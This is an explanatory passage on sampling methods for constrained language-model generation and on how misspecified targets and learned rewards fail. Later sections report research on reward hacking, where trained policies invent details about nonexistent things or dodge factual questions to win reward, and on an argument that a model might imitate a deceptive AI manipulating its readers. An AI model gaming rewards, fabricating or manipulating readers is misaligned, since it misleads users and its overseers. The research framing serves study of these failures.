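A Metropolis-Hastings chain samples from the target by repeatedly proposing a change to the current text x. It accepts the new text with a probability that depends on the ratio of the two texts' scores and on how likely the proposal is in each direction. Otherwise it stays at x. The normalizing constant Z cancels from the ratio of scores, so the chain doesn't need to compute it. In the toy world, if the proposal is equally likely to suggest a change in either direction, a move from "he runs" (score 0.5) to "he sings" (0.3) is accepted 60% of the time, and the reverse move is always accepted. If the chain can reach every text and doesn't cycle, its distribution approaches the target as the number of steps grows.

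Mireshghallah and colleagues use this algorithm in *Mix and Match*. At each step, they hide one word and use BERT, a language model that fills in missing words from the context on both sides, to propose a replacement. The chain then accepts or rejects the replacement based on the summed energies of the fluency model and the classifiers. Each output takes 8 to 15 passes over the sentence.

*Mix and Match* took 8 seconds to generate a 20-token sentence, compared with 16 seconds for PPLM and 0.4 for FUDGE, which steers GPT-2 with a classifier trained on partial texts. Human judges found *Mix and Match* more fluent than PPLM in 71% of comparisons at 12 tokens, 63% at 20 and 47% at 50. One possible reason for the decline is that reorganising a long text through single-word edits takes many more steps.

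Eikema and colleagues found evidence of this weakness when they tried to sample biographies of scientists, half of them about women. They started chains from the DPG policy's texts and made one-word edits with BERT. After 1,000 steps, 68% of the texts were about science and 27% were about women, almost the same percentages as at the start. When they ran one long chain and kept every thousandth text, all 1,000 texts were identical. They ran each chain only once, so an unlucky starting text may have made the results worse.

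Chains that propose whole new texts from the trained policy did much better. With ten proposals per output and the chain restarted for each output, 99% of the texts were about science and 41% about women, close to the results of quasi-rejection sampling using the same amount of compute. Without restarts, only 58% of the texts were distinct, because the chain repeats its current text whenever it rejects a proposal.

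Kim and colleagues also compared the two approaches, using a deliberately poor proposal. Halving the divergence from the target took 1.36 times as much computation as GUARD with quasi-rejection sampling and 10 times as much with the whole-text chain. They measured divergence only in the position of "amazing" within the text, which gives a lower bound on the full divergence. With Markov chains, there is also usually no practical way to estimate how far the chain still is from its target.

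### Gradient-based samplers

A language model represents each token as a vector. Gradient-based samplers compute which changes to these vectors would lower a text's energy fastest, then make those changes while adding random noise. This technique, called Langevin dynamics, works well for continuous quantities such as pixel values, but text is discrete, so most vectors don't correspond to any token.

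Du, Amini and colleagues (2024), in *Principled Gradient-based Markov Chain Monte Carlo for Text Generation*, show that three such samplers miss their targets even if they run forever:

- COLD samples from a distribution over all vectors, which can differ completely from the distribution over actual texts.
- MuCoLa takes a noisy step and moves to the nearest real token. But the slope of the energy at each token does not determine which token has the lower energy, just as knowing the slope at two places does not reveal which is higher.
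- SVS assumes that the regions of vectors nearest to each token all have the same volume under a bell-shaped distribution, which is false for real vocabularies.

In a toy model with two tokens, small enough to calculate the true distribution, COLD's samples were far from that distribution. MuCoLa's came fairly close for some step sizes but never matched it exactly.

The usual fix is to add the Metropolis–Hastings test. For MuCoLa, the test would require the probability of each jump to a nearest token, which is an integral over too many dimensions to compute. Du and colleagues therefore replace the jump by sampling a token directly, with higher probability for tokens nearer the end of the gradient step. These probabilities can be computed, so the test can be applied. They report that samplers that converge to the target distribution generally wrote more fluent text and met the requirements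 better. This was not guaranteed, since an incorrect sampler can have helpful biases.

### Sequential Monte Carlo

Rejection sampling has to finish a text before testing it. Sequential Monte Carlo saves work by dropping unpromising texts early. It uses V(s), the average future score of an unfinished text s, which also appears in the exact formula for next-token probabilities:

1. Start N texts in parallel with the base model.
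2. After each stage, multiply each text's weight by V(s) after the new tokens, divided by V(s) before them.
3. At chosen points, draw N texts from the current ones, with replacement and in proportion to their weights. Then reset the weights to be equal.
4. At the end, pick a text in proportion to its weight.

Suppose ten toy texts have begun, four with "she" and six with "he". V is 2 for "she" and 1.33 for "he", so the two groups have equal total weight. After resampling, about half the texts start with "she", as the target requires. In theory, the final sample approaches the target as N grows. With small N, many of the surviving texts may be copies with the same beginning.

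Hwang and colleagues apply this to AI agents in *Agentic Monte Carlo*. The target is the distribution over trajectories implied by KL-penalised RL, with the original agent as the base model. A trajectory is the agent's whole series of actions and observations. Computing the weights doesn't require token probabilities, so the method works on models available only through an API.

V has to be learned, so the researchers collect trajectories from the agent and train an open model with up to 11 billion parameters to predict future reward from the current state. The model predicts the average reward, whereas the exact formula uses the logarithm of the average of exp(reward/β), and the two can rank states differently. With β = 0.1, a state that leads to a reward of 1 half the time and 0 otherwise has an exact value of 9.3, while a state with a guaranteed reward of 0.6 has an exact value of 6. Dividing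 the average reward by β gives 5 and 6, which reverses the order.

The researchers ran 15 trajectories per task and reported the highest reward among them. "Best of 15" does the same without resampling.

| Environment | Agent | One trajectory | Best of 15 | Agentic Monte Carlo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Online shopping | GPT-4.1-mini | 0.113 | 0.403 | 0.488 |
| Online shopping | GPT-5.1 | 0.171 | 0.519 | 0.543 |
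| Science experiments | GPT-4.1-mini | 0.250 | 0.616 | 0.673 |
| Science experiments | GPT-5.1 | 0.090 | 0.533 | 0.597 |
| Crafting game | GPT-4.1-mini | 0.432 | 0.728 | 0.852 |
| Crafting game | GPT-5.1 | 0.691 | 0.889 | 0.790 |

Most of the improvement over a single trajectory comes from having 15 attempts, and resampling usually adds a little more. In the crafting game, however, resampling hurt GPT-5.1's performance. Hwang and colleagues suspect that this agent's short, confident trajectories gave the value model too little variety to learn from, so it discarded good attempts. Because they kept the best trajectory instead of drawing one by weight, the scores show that the method searches well, but not that its samples match the target.

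In some cases, sampling cost less than using a stronger model. On the science tasks, GPT-4.1-mini with Agentic Monte Carlo cost $0.06 and scored 0.673, while the best of 15 attempts by GPT-5.1 cost $0.18 and scored 0.533. But parallel attempts are possible only where the agent can practise without consequences, such as in a simulated shop, because 15 attempts at the same purchase in a real shop would result in 15 orders.

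### Exactness, cost and training

| Method | How exact? | Cost per output in the experiments | Training needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained policy alone | Approximate, sometimes breaks the rule | 1 draw | Policy |
| Rejection from the base model | Exact | 200 to 435 draws | None |
| GUARD | Always meets the rule, approximate proportions | 2.4 to 3.3 draws | Policy |
| Quasi-rejection sampling | Approaches the target, with an estimate of the distance | 10 to 1,000 draws for the GPT-2 targets | Policy, or a good prompt |
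| Markov chain with whole texts | Approaches the target, distance unknown | 10 to 1,000 proposals | Policy |
| Markov chain with small edits | Approaches the target, often very slowly | 8 seconds for 20 tokens | None for the generator |
| Sequential Monte Carlo | Approaches the target as N grows, given accurate future scores | 15 trajectories | Value model |

Training a proposal is worthwhile only if the developer needs enough outputs to offset the samples used in training. In the "amazing" experiment, Kim and colleagues compared methods after 800,000 training samples, and GUARD then saved about 433 draws per output. At that rate, the savings would offset the training samples after about 1,850 outputs, not counting the computation for gradient updates. Someone who needs a few hundred texts would do better to filter the base model, which would also give exact samples. A service that writes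 millions would avoid almost all of its sampling computation with GUARD, but its output distribution would diverge slightly from the target.

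## Can a well-matched target still be the wrong one?

Even if training succeeds completely and the policy π equals the target p, the model can still write the wrong texts, because the target reflects only what the designer put into the score. Korbak and colleagues separate this failure from poor approximation, and their Bayesian paper happens to contain an example. To describe a model that never curses, they multiply the base model by a factor b(x), defined as 1 if a text contains a curse and 0 otherwise. Taken literally, this definition gives zero probability to every text without a curse.

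The slip did no harm, because anyone who reads the formula can correct it. The main argument for explicit targets is that a designer can read the score, check which base-model texts it favours, revise it, and estimate KL(p‖a), all before training starts. How much this helps depends on what is wrong with the score.

### Detectors that accept the wrong texts

When Khalifa and colleagues ask for texts about sports, what they require is texts that a classifier labels as being about sports.

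Suppose the designer wants a property that occurs in 0.001 of the base model's texts. A detector recognises all of these, but it also wrongly accepts 0.001 of the rest. It then accepts about 0.002 of all texts, and half of those lack the property. Half the outputs of a model that matches the filtered target will also lack it, but any evaluation with the same detector will show 100% compliance. The faulty target's divergence from the base model is −ln 0.002 ≈ 6.2 nats, compared with 6.9 for the correct target, so the faulty target looks like the more conservative choice.

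In general, let s be the true frequency of the property, t the share of genuine texts that the detector accepts, and f the share of other texts that it accepts. The genuine share of the target is

s·t / (s·t + (1 − s)·f).

With t = 1 and f = 0.001, the same detector is nearly harmless for common properties and useless for very rare ones.

| True frequency in base model | Genuine share of the target |
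|---|---|
| 10% | 99% |
| 1% | 91% |
| 0.1% | 50% |
| 0.01% | 9% |

Detector errors also distort proportions. About 7.4% of the base model's biographies are about women. If a pronoun rule flags 90% of those and wrongly flags 2% of the others, a target that sets the flagged share to 50% makes the true share of women only 39.5%.

Inspection is a good way to detect wrongly accepted texts. A sample of 100,000 base-model texts would contain about 200 that the detector accepts, and reading 50 of those would give the share of wrong ones to within about 7 percentage points. Drawing the sample would take about five hours at the speed Khalifa and colleagues reported for GPT-2. The designer could then require that a second detector also accept each text. If the second detector's errors were as rare as the first's and independent of them, 99.9% of the target would be genuine. If it repeated half of the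 first detector's errors, 67% would be genuine. Two classifiers trained on the same labels may well share errors.

Wrongly rejected texts are much harder to find. If the detector misses half of the genuine texts in this example, the missed ones make up one in 2,000 of the texts it rejects. Nobody will find them by casual reading, and the target never produces them.

### Rewards with heavy-tailed errors

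A learned reward can be wrong by any amount, and a KL penalty is meant to limit the damage by keeping the policy near texts that the reward model scores sensibly. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that this penalty can fail. The title refers to Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. They write the reward as V + X, where V is the true value of a text and X is the error.

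The result applies to rewards that are heavy-tailed under the base model, meaning that the chance of a reward above t shrinks more slowly than any exponential e^(−kt) with k > 0. For such a reward, there are policies with both an arbitrarily high average reward and an arbitrarily small KL divergence from the base model. If V is light-tailed, the average V of these policies approaches the base model's as the divergence shrinks, so they can earn very high rewards while being almost no better than the base model.

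To construct one, pick a high threshold t and raise the total probability of texts with rewards above t to c/t, for some constant c. These texts contribute more than t · c/t = c to the average reward. The divergence is roughly

(c/t) · ln( 1 / chance of a reward above t under the base model ).

When the reward distribution has a heavy tail, the logarithm grows more slowly than the threshold t, so the KL divergence falls towards zero as t rises. It stays near c if the tail is exponential, because the logarithm then grows as fast as t. The table shows both cases for c = 10, and every policy in it raises the average reward by about 10 or more.

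| Threshold t | Share of texts above t | KL from base, tail t⁻³ | KL from base, tail e⁻ᵗ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10% | 1.06 | 9.67 |
| 1,000 | 1% | 0.15 | 9.94 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.001% | 0.0003 | 10.00 |

When the reward is heavy-tailed, the average of exp(r(x)/β) over base-model texts is infinite for every β. That average is Z, so a(x)·exp(r(x)/β) cannot be normalised and KL-penalised RL has no target. Real models write texts of limited length, so the number of texts is finite and so is Z. A target then exists, but a few greatly overrated texts may hold most of its probability.

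Filtering for high reward is no safer. Kwa and colleagues show that if the reward's error X is independent of the true value V and has a sufficiently heavier tail, raising the threshold brings the average V of the texts that pass back to the base model's average. This happens because nearly all of those texts pass due to error.

This failure cannot occur when the reward is bounded, as it is for a verifier that gives 0 or 1. A bounded reward may still give bad texts the highest score, and Kwa and colleagues warn that clipping an unbounded reward can introduce other errors. For example, a stock-trading agent with clipped rewards gets the same reward for every loss beyond the clipping threshold, however large.

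If true value V and error X are independent and light-tailed, and V has no upper limit, lowering β raises the average V without limit. Without independence, this can fail. Suppose V is normally distributed with standard deviation 1, and the reward is exact except for texts with V between −1 and 1, where its error has standard deviation 2. The highest rewards then go almost entirely to texts in that range. Kwa and colleagues give the limiting value of V as 0, while direct calculation gives 1. In either case, V levels off while the reward keeps rising.

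To test whether real reward models are heavy-tailed, Kwa and colleagues used Starling 7B-alpha, an open reward model, to score 16,000 texts generated by Llama 7B-chat. The rewards were close to normally distributed. They also searched directly for token strings with high rewards, and the best one scored 2.24, against an average of 0.33, but its log-probability under the language model was about −1,340. At β = 0.005, the target would give this string a probability of at most e⁻⁹⁵⁹. At β = 0.001, which GX-Chen and colleagues describe as a common setting, the same bound no longer rules the string out.

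This is reassuring, but it covers only two reward models, one with just 1.4 billion parameters, and a limited search. It also doesn't explain why over-optimisation still happens. Kwa and colleagues suspect that it happens because errors and true value are dependent, as in the example with middling texts.

### Over-optimisation in recent experiments

The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) reports that the gap between learned and true reward grows with optimisation across alignment methods and model sizes. Retraining the reward model on new feedback slows this growth, but helps less each time.

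*Rent-Seeking Language Models* (Wang, Du and colleagues, 2026) provides the most detailed recent measurements. They trained policies with 1 to 1.7 billion parameters against small reward models and used the average of two larger reward models as the standard of true quality. Between 41% and 66% of the gain in learned reward was not matched by a gain in the standard. Quality levelled off rather than collapsing, and its largest drop from its peak was 0.10 standard deviations. An exploratory run with a weaker KL penalty (β = 0.001) lost 0.067, while runs with β = 0.01 and 0.05 lost at most 0.007.

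A KL penalty seems to limit the harm in practice, even if it guarantees little in theory. *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF* (2025) reports that a 2.8-billion-parameter model over-optimised rapidly at learning rates above 10⁻⁷ when trained without a reference model, whereas training with a KL constraint was stable at 10⁻⁶.

The policies learned different things depending on the reward model's errors. Wang and colleagues asked ordinary factual questions and questions about 300 studies, laws, companies and other things that do not exist.

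| Behaviour | Policy | Before RL | Trained with Qwen reward model | Trained with Llama reward model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invents details about nonexistent things | Qwen | 83% | 97% | 17% |
| Invents details about nonexistent things | Llama | 95% | 100% | 30% |
| Leaves factual questions unanswered | Qwen | 10% | 10% | 67% |
| Leaves factual questions unanswered | Llama | 21% | 10% | 98% |

Neither reward model checked facts. On answers written before RL, the Qwen model scored confident fabrications well above honest admissions of uncertainty. After training, the Llama model gave higher scores to answers that explained how to look something up. A developer who tested only for fabrication would have called the Llama model a success. The two models had almost the same accuracy on held-out comparisons (both 0.798), so this standard measure would not have revealed the problem either.

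### Faults that no requirement mentions

In that table, the models invented details in 83% and 95% of cases before any reward was involved. A minimal-KL target keeps both these falsehoods and the base model's fluency because none of its requirements calls for changing them. Korbak and colleagues list offensiveness, social bias and dishonesty among the faults language models pick up from their training data.

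Wang and colleagues observed something like this with sycophancy. Their reward models gave about the same reward whether or not an answer followed a wrong suggestion from the user, and the tendency to follow such suggestions stayed within 9 percentage points of its starting level during training.

A requirement can also make a fault it doesn't cover more common. Suppose 60% of a model's answers are hedged and 5% of those are false, while 40% are confident and 20% of those are false. Overall, 11% of answers are false. If we require confidence, the target distribution includes only the confident answers, so 20% of its answers are false.

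The remedy is to add another requirement. Removing the inventions from the two models above would take an average divergence of at least 1.8 and 3.0 nats on those prompts, if sampled answers had the same rates as the ones Wang and colleagues tested. Divergences of that size are acceptable, but someone has to think of the fault and have a way to detect it. A program can fairly easily check whether a text mentions a woman, but no program can decide whether an arbitrary sentence is true. A learned judge of truth would add its own errors to the score, and possibly the base model's too if the two share their pretraining.

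### Rare requirements and unwanted sources

A detector can be right about every text and the target can still go wrong. The base model learned from many kinds of authors, so we can think of its texts as coming from several sources. Filtering changes how much each source contributes:

source's share of the target = (its share of base-model texts) · (share of its texts that pass) / Z.

For example, suppose a filter keeps only five-star reviews. If 5% of all reviews are paid advertisements that always give five stars, and 20% of honest reviews give five stars, the filter raises the share of paid reviews from 5% to 21%.

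*Conditioning Predictive Models* (Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues, 2023) develops this into an argument about advanced AI. It treats a language model as a predictor that infers what state of the world would have produced the text it sees. Asked in 1990 for an exceptionally strong chess game, such a model would have predicted one played by a great human player. By 2022, the most likely author of such a game was a computer. As AI systems improve and write more of the internet, a model given demanding requirements will increasingly predict what an AI would write.

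This matters if some of the predicted AIs are hostile. Suppose the model gives a probability of 1 in 10,000 to the existence of a deceptive AI that could produce whatever text we ask for. That AI accounts for 1% of the filtered target if humans would meet the requirement once in 100 attempts, and 99% if they would meet it once in a million. Hubinger and colleagues' main example is a request for a complete solution to AI safety, which the model might answer by imitating a hostile AI's attempt to manipulate its readers. The model could make a harmful prediction of what such an AI would write without having seen one or being one.

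The argument depends on the model working as a predictor of the world, and Hubinger and colleagues list other possibilities, including that it is a loose collection of heuristics. They consider it plausible but uncertain that reinforcement learning from human feedback produces a conditioned predictor, and worry that it may instead produce an agent with its own goals. The Bayesian result for KL penalties describes an ideal limit, and they regard it as only suggestive of what happens in practice. They also allow that a model given an improbable text might infer an innocent explanation, such as a world where the research is further along.

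They offer little direct evidence. In one example, a GPT-3.5 model wrote an article about the future of AI and credited it at the end to "an AI writer". They concede that fine-tuning may have inclined the model to describe itself as an AI. Going from paid reviews to hostile superintelligence requires nearly all of these assumptions, although the general point about sources doesn't depend on any of them.

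Hubinger and colleagues suggest asking for no more than the model can deliver, and using bounded rewards to limit how far the target can move. With rewards between 0 and 1, the odds between two sources can change by a factor of at most exp(1/β), whereas a hard filter can change them by any factor. At β = 0.2 the limit is 148, so a source that accounts for 1 in 10,000 of the base model's texts can make up at most about 1.5% of the target.

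The estimated divergence from the base model shows the designer that a requirement is rare, but not where the successes come from. For a one-in-a-million requirement, it is 13.8 nats whether they come from gifted humans or from a worse source. The designer would need about a million draws from the base model to see one example, and reading it is little protection against a text written to mislead its reader. Inspection is therefore weakest in the cases that worry Hubinger and colleagues most.

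### Inspecting a neural score

Unlike a list of required words, a reward model with billions of parameters can't be understood by reading it, so people have to run it and inspect samples. Even the reward built from 14 named features, whose coefficients anyone can read, relies on a language model to score most of those features.

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting How RLHF Responds to Reward-Model Edits Before Training*, tested how much samples can reveal. Changing the reward slightly, by Δr, changes the target's average of a feature f by approximately

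covariance of f and Δr / β,

with the covariance taken over answers to the same prompt. If answers with more headings gain reward, headings will become more common. Early in training the same rule holds with a different constant in place of 1/β. The forecast requires only samples from the current policy and scores from the old and new reward models.

The researchers retrained a reward model in eight versions that valued headings, list markers, closing summaries and lists of resources differently. They drew 16 answers to each of 200 prompts from each of six policies and fixed their forecasts before running the training. The forecasts agreed across the six policies for 20 changes, and after 200 steps all 20 had gone in the predicted direction. The forecasts also accounted for 82% of the size of the changes in headings, list markers and length. These figures exclude two of the eight versions,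 which made answers run to the length limit.

A second forecast used only the changes in how much the reward model rewarded each named feature. It accounted for 50%. The difference came mainly from length, which was not one of those features. Scoring whole samples revealed an effect that a list of known features missed, which is encouraging for inspecting neural scores.

Forecasts of quality stayed accurate for less time. Wang and colleagues also ranked the edits by how much they expected each one to widen the gap between the learned reward and a stronger standard. Over the first 30 steps, the forecast and actual rankings had a correlation of 0.94. By step 200, the order of the deliberately edited versions had reversed, although three ordinary upgrades of the reward model stayed in the same order.

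One reason to expect trouble is that samples from the base model may not include the texts that are likely under the target. Suppose rewards are normally distributed under the base model with a standard deviation of 1. At β = 1, the target's average reward is one standard deviation above the base model's, and KL(p‖a) is 0.5 nats. A modest sample from the base model covers that region well. At β = 0.1, the target's average is ten standard deviations above the base model's, and the divergence is 50 nats. A batch of 20,000 texts would rarely contain any more than about four standard deviations above the base model's average, so the designer could not use it to read typical texts from the target or reliably estimate the divergence.

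Training may never reach the target. In the same study, the policies' responses levelled off at about half of what the exact target implies. This limits the damage from a bad score, but it also means that nobody has observed what the target would produce. When the researchers repeated the covariance calculation at a later checkpoint, some incentives had grown and others had changed sign. A designer using a neural score therefore has to repeat the inspection during training, using samples from the current policy.
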